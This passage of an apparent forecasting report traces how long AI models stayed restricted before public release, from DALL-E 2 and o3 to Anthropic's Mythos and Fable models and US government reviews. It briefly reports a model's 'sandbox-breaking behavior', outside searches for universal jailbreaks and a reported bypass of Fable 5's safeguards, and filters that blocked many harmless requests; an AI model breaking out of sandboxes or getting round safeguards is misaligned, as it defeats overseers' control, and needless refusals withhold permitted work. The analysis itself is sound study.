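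This makes comparisons between developers unreliable. A company that shows research early will have long intervals in the record, while a secretive one will have short intervals or none. How finished a model is when it is announced matters more for a forecast than how long the company's previous model took. Prices, a named subscription plan and a stated release window all suggest that the developer is close to release. OpenAI was selling credits for DALL-E 2 after 105 days, although the model's description as a research project would have suggested a longer wait, and Kahn noted that OpenAI's language research had often taken about 18 months to reach commercial products.

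### Timing against rivals

No developer in these cases said that it had announced or opened a model because of a competitor, so the evidence that competition mattered is limited to dates. OpenAI presented Sora on 15 February 2024, the day Google announced Gemini 1.5, and o3 on 20 December 2024, a day after Google released an experimental reasoning model. Both announcements look like attempts to take attention from Google. An early preview is an easy way to do that, since the developer needs a demonstration but no product.

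Coincidence is a serious alternative explanation, though. If a company's rivals made notable announcements on 40 of the year's 250 working days (an invented figure), about one in six of its own announcements would fall on such a day by chance, and about three in ten would fall on such a day or the day after. OpenAI had also planned a product announcement for each of 12 working days that December, and it announced o3 on the last.

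The end of DALL-E 2's waiting list is a better test because more of the sequence is known. On 28 September 2022, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported OpenAI's explanation that safety concerns had required a gradual approach. VentureBeat's coverage also mentioned competitors that had already opened: Midjourney, whose open beta began in mid-July, and Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published 37 days earlier.

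Competition probably did not cause the July expansion. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, already hoped in April to launch the product that summer, and OpenAI could hardly have built a paid service in the few days after Midjourney opened. It is harder to explain why OpenAI removed the waiting list in September, because either of two changes would have been reason enough. By then anyone could make pictures with Stable Diffusion and switch off its filter, so each extra week of restriction lost OpenAI customers and prevented little misuse. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the largest GPT-2. DALL-E 2's filters had also improved by September.

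### GPT-4's text model: public with a waiting list

On 14 March 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) correctly reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4, but a developer who then applied for API access might have waited until July to get it. Both dates are for the text model.

Under the default definition, GPT-4's text model was public from the first day, because anyone in a supported country could pay for ChatGPT Plus and use it. Only its image input counts as a restricted case, because no subscriber could use it in March.

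The subscription was a poor substitute for developers, who needed the API to call GPT-4 from their own programs. The API also let them prescribe the model's style and task, which ChatGPT users could not yet do in the same way. A forecaster asking about the API had to choose between two end dates. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) reported that the API opened on 6 July, 114 days after the launch. But on that day OpenAI admitted only existing API customers who had paid a bill, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. It promised new developers access by the end of the month, 139 days after the launch.

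The payment condition did not require anyone at OpenAI to judge the customer, so it was not individual approval. But it excluded developers who had just signed up, so "anyone" could use the API only once the second group had access. OpenAI later wrote that it had made GPT-4 generally available to all developers in July, without giving the day. A contract on "general availability" would probably have paid out on 6 July, because OpenAI used those words.

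The API's delay is mainly evidence of limited capacity. OpenAI trusted the model enough to sell it to the public, and when it opened the API, it made further increases in usage limits depend on available computing power. A waiting list for one way of using a model is weak evidence that the developer thinks the model is dangerous if customers can get access another way.

### The two versions of o3

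OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 with test results from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1 and keeps some of them private. On the private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's limit on computing cost, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access. It expected to release a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards.

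OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. In February, Altman announced that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this on 4 April, and o3 came out on 16 April. For the seven weeks before the reversal, a forecaster who believed the company would have expected o3 never to be released as a separate model.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it had shown in December, adjusted for chat and everyday products and using less computation. ARC Prize retested o3 after the release and published scores of 41% and 53% at the low and medium settings for how long the model reasons. The released model also scored lower on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported more than 25% in December, while Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the test, measured about 10% for the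 released o3, though with a different set-up and a partly different selection of problems.

The model released in April lacked some of the ability shown in December, but it could use tools such as web search while it reasoned. The December configuration spent very large amounts of computation on each puzzle, and few customers would have paid for it.

| What counts as the release of o3 | First public day | Days from 20 December 2024 |
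|---|---|---|
| A tool built on a version of o3 (ChatGPT's "deep research") | 2 February 2025 | 44 |
| A model that OpenAI calls o3 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| An OpenAI model that matches the 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | 11 December 2025 | 356 |
| The version shown in December | Never | No end date |

The third row refers to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at a small fraction of the cost per puzzle, but OpenAI's public models had surpassed the previewed o3 on many practical tasks months before that. The usual answer is 117 days because it goes by the developer's own name for the model, which most contracts would have accepted. When a preview gets record scores, a forecaster should still check how much computation was used. If it was far more than a subscription could pay for, the model released under that name is likely to be weaker.

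### Voice Engine, with no end date

OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024. The model uses text and a 15-second recording to produce speech that sounds like the recorded person. A few partners were already using it, for instance to translate videos and to help patients who had lost their speech. OpenAI said it was not releasing the technology widely because of the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year. It said it had not decided whether it ever would, and gave no date.

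OpenAI said in the preview that Voice Engine also produced ChatGPT's preset voices, which the public had been hearing since 25 September 2023. OpenAI said then that it was limiting the new voice technology to voice chat, using the voices of actors it had hired, and to partners such as the music service Spotify, which was translating podcasts in the podcasters' own voices. Anyone could use the model in ChatGPT, but only approved partners could use it to copy a voice. The restriction applies to a function, as with GPT-4's image input, and the interval could start on either the September date or the date of the preview.

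A year after the preview, OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine with a limited group. By the end of 2025 it offered custom voices through its API, but only to approved customers, and it required a recording of the speaker giving consent. That resembles a trusted access programme more than a public release, and OpenAI did not present it as the opening of Voice Engine. The case is therefore censored at the end of 2025, 642 days after the preview and 828 days after the Spotify pilot. Whether the restriction has continued since then is uncertain.

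This wait lasted because OpenAI had no way to let strangers copy their own voices but not other people's. Filters improve slowly on this problem because the permitted and harmful uses produce the same kind of recording. The product worked, and more computing capacity would not have ended the wait, since OpenAI was already serving the preset voices to a mass audience.

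## Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and the versions that stay restricted

In 2026 Anthropic had a filtering problem with Claude Mythos Preview that was similar to Voice Engine's. The general-purpose model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the sender wants to repair it or exploit it.

Anthropic ended up offering one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which sends most risky security and biology requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos answers more of them, but only for users Anthropic has approved. The first Fable came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos was still restricted in November 2026.

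### From the leak to Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model, and Anthropic confirms that outsiders are testing it | −12 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access | 0 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 comes out with the first cyber blocks | 9 |
| 28 May | Anthropic expects a wider release "in the coming weeks" | 51 |
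| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public, and Mythos 5 replaces Mythos Preview for approved users | 63 |

Nolan (2026) first reported on the model in *Fortune*, after Anthropic accidentally left descriptions of it in a publicly accessible data store. The company then confirmed that "early access customers" were trying it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's official announcement, introduced a programme of the same name for securing important software. The programme had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

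The 63 days run from 7 April, when Anthropic announced the terms of access. Read literally, the default definition would start the interval on 26 March, when Anthropic said publicly that outsiders had the model, and make it 75 days. I don't use the earlier date because Anthropic was responding to a leak and had not yet announced the terms. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

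Amazon's cloud division also listed the model on 7 April. It was available only as part of Project Glasswing, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), so a forecaster could not count its listing in a public catalogue as a release.

In April, Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It described the public use of "Mythos-class" models, meaning models of about that ability, as an eventual goal and gave no date. On 28 May, when it launched Claude Opus 4.8, the latest model in its main public line, Anthropic said it was making swift progress on safeguards and expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported the statement the same day.

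Five days later, however, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access. Fable 5 came out a week later. A forecaster who trusted the more recent statement over the earlier one would have expected a much longer wait.

### Why Anthropic limited access, and what the partners did

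Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

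Anthropic expected other developers to have models with such abilities before long, and some of those developers might be less careful about who used their models. It restricted access so that the organisations responsible for important software could find and repair flaws first. This gave the delay a more concrete purpose than GPT-2's. OpenAI's partners had mostly studied what GPT-2 could do, while these organisations could make repairs that would last after attackers got an equally strong model.

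The reaction was also friendlier than in 2019, at least from one independent developer. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Partners used the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test their defences with simulated attacks, and write fixes. Anthropic paid for much of this with up to $100 million in usage credits. An update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* added that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software.

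These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they don't show how many of the flaws a public model would have found with the same effort. Anthropic also said that people could no longer verify, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. If so, the value of the head start depended on how quickly partners installed repairs, and further weeks of searching would add less than the first weeks did.

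The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

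Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Two hundred organisations are at most 0.2% of that number. A programme that chose its members one at a time could not grow to that size, so Anthropic needed either a public version or a way for large numbers of people to apply.

### The trial on Opus 4.7

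Anthropic planned from the start to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous model. It released that model, Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Project Glasswing. During training, Anthropic had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities without weakening its others. It also added safeguards that automatically detected and blocked prohibited or high-risk security requests.

A public trial can reveal things that laboratory tests miss, such as how often the blocks stop harmless work. Anthropic had 54 days of experience with ordinary customers before it released Fable 5. It also opened a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply to have some of the blocks lifted. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who got approval three hours after being blocked. Exemptions could therefore be quick at that stage, but one case is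 little evidence of typical waiting times.

The trial was less informative about determined attackers. Someone who wants to break into computer systems has less reason to spend weeks getting round the filters on a weaker model. Even if nobody had got past the blocks on Opus 4.7, the same blocks might have failed on a more capable model.

### How Fable 5 handles risky requests

Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the restricted version.

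Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little. In biology and chemistry, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so Fable 5 passed on most requests in those fields, including many from researchers with harmless aims.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them on a large scale. To help detect them, it required customers to let it keep their Mythos-class traffic for 30 days.

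Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. If that is right, most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless, and the earlier filters were much broader than necessary.

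### How long the public waited, under each reading

| What counts as the release | First public day | Days from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview itself | Never, and Anthropic had no plan for it | No end date |
| A safeguarded Mythos-class model (Fable 5) | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Any Mythos model with fewer safeguards that everyone can use | None by the end of November 2026 | Over 230 |

The middle row involves a change of model as well as added safeguards. Fable 5 is the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to approved users on the same day. Mythos 5 was in most cases comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and cost less than half as much. Fable 5 is therefore a safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, and someone who insisted on the original weights would still be waiting. (Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 later in June under a US government order, but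 this doesn't change its release date.)

The interval between Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version was zero days, as it was for the next two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for those models on 9 November. Anthropic probably needed the 63 days to build and test its first set of filters, which it could then adapt for later models. Forecasting the same wait for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 would have been wrong both times.

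Anthropic has not yet released an unfiltered Mythos to the public, so the wait for one is a censored case. How much the Mythos name matters is also unclear, because Anthropic restricts unfiltered use of its other strong models too. In a company test that asked models to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which the public can use with safeguards on, found 81.3% with them off. The restricted Mythos 5.1 had found 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ordinary customers can therefore already use a model that is better at this work than Mythos 5.1, but its filters limit their use of that ability.

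Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 without approval through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. They receive a list of findings but can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said that direct access carried the most risk because an attacker could steer the model towards harmful work. Voice Engine's preset voices had worked similarly. A contract that counted any product built on Mythos might have paid out after 136 days.

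### Safeguards and commercial pressure as causes of the release

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 when the safeguards were ready. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The order of events is consistent with this. Anthropic said in April what safeguards it needed, tried them on a weaker model, reported progress in May and released Fable 5 in June.

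The statement of 2 June is harder to explain, because Anthropic is unlikely to have gone from lacking adequate safeguards to having them in a week. It may have written the text earlier, or still been waiting for final test results. But Anthropic also said in that post that making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge, and in the Fable 5 launch post it said it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". This suggests that the filters were already strong enough, or nearly so, by early June, and that Anthropic then gave up some precision, accepting that they would also block many harmless requests.

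Commercial motives may have influenced that decision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and a company about to sell shares benefits from having its best model on sale. But the filing is weak evidence about the launch date, because Anthropic had already promised the release by 28 May, apparently a few days before it filed. Anthropic would have spent months preparing for a listing, though, so commercial planning could have influenced the May promise too.

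Computing capacity limited how Anthropic sold Fable 5 but did not delay the launch. Subscribers got the model at no extra charge until 22 June. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them separately until it had enough capacity to include the model in their plans again. Anthropic said it would "rather give access sooner than later", whereas a company waiting for capacity would have released the model later or limited it to paying API customers. Fable 5's lower price suggests that it was cheaper to run, which would have made a public launch easier, although companies also cut prices for other reasons.

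Safeguards best explain why Fable 5 did not come out in April. Commercial pressure may help explain why Anthropic released it in June with filters the company considered too strict, rather than taking longer to refine them. The dates can't show how much longer Anthropic would have waited without that pressure.

### Whether GPT-5.5 had already caught up

Keeping Mythos Preview restricted would have prevented less misuse if a rival's public model could already do the same things. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 post in the newsletter Point Estimate, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests. GPT-5.5 was already public about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

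| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on AISI's simulated company network, out of 10 attempts | 3 | 2 |
| Score on CyberGym, a test of cyber abilities | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Lead over the earlier trend on cyber tests, median estimate | 0.75 months | 1.36 months |
| The same lead, 90th percentile | 2.6 months | 4.8 months |

The author used only published results, including figures from AISI and Microsoft. For each test with enough history, the author fitted a straight line over time to the logits of the best scores before Mythos Preview. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Logits stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to fall or rise, so a straight line can describe progress better. A model's lead is the time between its date and the date when the line reaches its score.

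To estimate the uncertainty, the author repeatedly resampled the data, each time refitting the line and taking the median lead across the tests. The last two rows of the table come from the distribution of these medians. The estimate for GPT-5.5 uses only the tests with results for that model, so the two estimates aren't based on exactly the same tests.

Some of these results are too imprecise to distinguish the models. If both had a true success rate of 25% on the simulated network, their results would still differ by at least one success in about four out of five comparisons of ten attempts each. Completing the attack was also a smaller advance than it sounded, because Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, though it had never finished. CyberGym is more useful because Mythos Preview's score on it was almost exactly on the trend.

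The resampling covers uncertainty in the trend line but not every other source of error, and the author called the combined estimate more of a sanity check than a formal analysis. The author also dated Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, so its lead may come partly from the earlier date. Correcting this would strengthen the case that Mythos Preview was close to the trend.

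The analysis excluded evidence that was hard to compare, such as the old flaws Mythos Preview found in real software. Two models with the same test scores might differ in how often they find unknown flaws. AISI's simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and neither model completed AISI's harder network test. The scores may also overstate what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-5.5, if OpenAI's safeguards blocked the same kinds of work. But GPT-5.5 cost about four to five times less per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), so it might have done better if both models had had the same budget.

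On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months. If the Point Estimate comparison is right, OpenAI had already reached that level on cyber tests. The two sides disagree partly because they compared different things. Anthropic's chart put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend in general ability, but that trend included only Anthropic's own models. With other developers included, the post estimated a lead of one to two months. At the earlier rate of progress, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about the time Fable 5 came out.

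Even so, GPT-5.5's cyber scores probably did not cause the release. If Anthropic had thought restricting cyber abilities was pointless because the public already had them, it would have had little reason to block them in Fable 5. Instead, it released everything except the cyber abilities, where GPT-5.5 had most clearly caught up. Competition for programmers and office workers as customers is a more plausible cause. Mythos Preview's clearest lead on a test the author trusted was about three months, in software engineering, though the author suspected that the model had memorised some of the solutions. Each month of restriction kept Anthropic from selling the model where it had the greatest advantage.

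As a hosted model, GPT-5.5 also put less pressure on Anthropic's restriction than Stable Diffusion's downloadable weights had put on DALL-E 2's.

### Who can use the restricted versions

Trusted access programmes let developers keep a version restricted while still giving it to some people who have a good use for it. OpenAI was already running one for security work when Anthropic released Fable 5, and Axios described it as a similar two-tier system. OpenAI vetted researchers and organisations before giving them models that could help with cyber defence. Its models for approved users have included GPT-5.4-Cyber for security and GPT-Rosalind for biology.

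Escape, a security company, announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. As an example of work that needs such access, it described asking a model to find a broken permission check and prove that someone could exploit it. A defender does this before repairing the fault, but the request also describes an attack, so a filter that checks only the request may have to block defenders along with attackers. Escape's praise for the programmes is weak evidence of their value because it was advertising its membership.

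Anthropic's programme has grown considerably since April. At first it lifted blocks only on Opus 4.7, while Mythos Preview went to organisations Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access and included Mythos 5.1 in all of them, and it later added Mythos 5.2. The conditions below come from the version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* current in early December.

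| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None | Up to 25 |

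An independent researcher or someone who hunts bugs for rewards can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. Applicants need government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts properly. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks and evidence of professional work, such as security certifications or a recognised testing accreditation. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

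Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things, and classifiers may block permitted work by mistake. Approved users also can't pass their access on. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers could give Mythos their own instructions. Such a product could open the model to the public through one approved company's website.

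Biology researchers have a separate route to access. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of them a version with the cyber filters but without the biology and chemistry filters. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Under these programmes, the wait depends on who wants access. In April, an independent bug hunter had no way to apply for Mythos Preview. After 6 October, 182 days later, the same person could apply for Mythos 5.1 and expect an answer in about two days. Someone who only wants to avoid Fable's filters still has no date for getting access. By the default definition, Mythos remains restricted for both.

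Anthropic had not made any of its restricted Mythos versions public by the end of November 2026. It replaced each one with a newer restricted version. It is uncertain whether OpenAI has opened GPT-5.4-Cyber or GPT-Rosalind to everyone. OpenAI had a newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, by November, and it limited the cyber features of its public flagship, GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI also still separates its public models from those it gives to security professionals.

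Trusted access may make a full release less likely. Many of the people with the best reasons to want an unfiltered model can now get one by applying, and everyone else has less reason to complain as the public filters become more precise. The developer can sell to both groups without the risk of removing the safeguards for everyone. The arrangement would be harder to justify if another developer published the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers could remove that model's safeguards while Anthropic's ordinary customers were still restricted by its filters.

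## Government testing, government orders and the release of GPT-5.6

In most cases so far, the developer alone decided who could use a model before its public release. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. It imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that led Anthropic to shut both models down, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers first. Governments had already been testing unreleased models for years, but almost none of that testing shows up in release intervals.

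### How long evaluators get

The US counterpart of the UK's AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026 it renegotiated them and made new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* adds that developers often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can look for national security risks in the model itself. Private evaluators include Apollo Research, SecureBio and METR, a research organisation that measures what models can do without human help.

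| Model and release | Evaluator | Published access or testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
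| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI and CAISI | 8 days and one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI and CAISI | 3 working days and one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger had Claude Opus 4.6 collect them from developers' and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list omits the many models with no published testing time, so these times may not be typical.

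Most of them are short by the standard of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 met it. METR got access on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A few days may be enough to rerun existing tests on a new model, but they leave little time to design new ones.

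Even the four weeks of testing before GPT-5's launch did not lengthen its release interval. The testing was confidential, so GPT-5 counts as public from its first day. If OpenAI had announced METR's access on 10 July, the interval would have been 28 days.

The testing may still have delayed some launches, though probably by less than its full length. Evaluators often test an early version while the developer is finishing the model. METR, for example, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. If the developer needs that time anyway, the test doesn't delay the launch. Testing counts toward the interval only when someone announces it while it is under way, as OpenAI did with o3, and METR's three weeks were less than a fifth of o3's 117-day interval.

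### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June, President Donald Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models", which are those whose cyber abilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The tests behind that decision are classified, so forecasters can't look up whether a new model is covered.

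Under the order, a developer can choose to ask the government whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help it select "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order states that nothing in the section covering these steps authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), taking part may still become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declined would risk harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

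News reports differed on when the 30-day review takes place. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, described a review before public release, while Reuters described one before partners get access. The text of the order supports Reuters' account, since developers are to give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". BGR, a lobbying firm, interprets the order the same way in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and reports that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, which some industry officials had tried to cut to 14.

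The difference greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days. The public could get the model on 1 October if the Associated Press's reading is right. Under the order's wording, the partners could get it that day, and the order doesn't limit how long they have it before the public does. If the review was confidential, the release interval would start on 1 October. If the developer had announced on 1 September that the government had the model, the interval would start then and be 30 days longer, even though the public got the model on the same day.

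Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government only a week. It could also release the model to partners and the public on the same day, once the review was over. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review. A company that plans for the review early enough may not have to delay its release.

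### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order's clause against licensing limits only what the order itself authorises, so the government kept its other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them to require Anthropic, in a private letter, to get US permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

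The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

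| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to approved users |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts it off for all users | Anthropic shuts it off for all users |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Some US organisations get it back |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
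| 1 July | The public gets it back | Anthropic restores access for approved users |

Sources differ on who got access in the partial return on 26 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic described the recipients as "trusted" US organisations, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only government organisations. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that companies and government agencies got access, which would explain the difference. On 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand Mythos 5's use within Project Glasswing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

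Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and this worried the government. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow. It said that the software flaws found using the bypass were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without one. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only a summary of the government's case to compare with Anthropic's.

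Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If so, cooperating with government testers did not protect the release from a later order. A few weeks of testing that finds no universal jailbreak can't rule out that someone will later find a narrower one, and the government had not said in advance how serious a weakness would have to be for it to intervene.

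It is unclear what changed between 12 and 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that Anthropic had to reassure White House officials that it could limit attempts to get round the safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls in a letter that listed Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Neither side described any technical changes, according to NDTV Profit, so the promises may have mattered more than any repair.

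Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. The public had first been able to use it on 9 June, so this was a withdrawal after release and doesn't count as a release interval. The wait from the announcement of Mythos Preview to public release remains 63 days. Someone who started following the story on 12 June might mistakenly record the 19 days as a quick release. A betting contract on whether Anthropic would release a Mythos-class model by 30 June would normally have paid out on 9 June, although nobody could use Fable 5 on 30 June.

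### GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July

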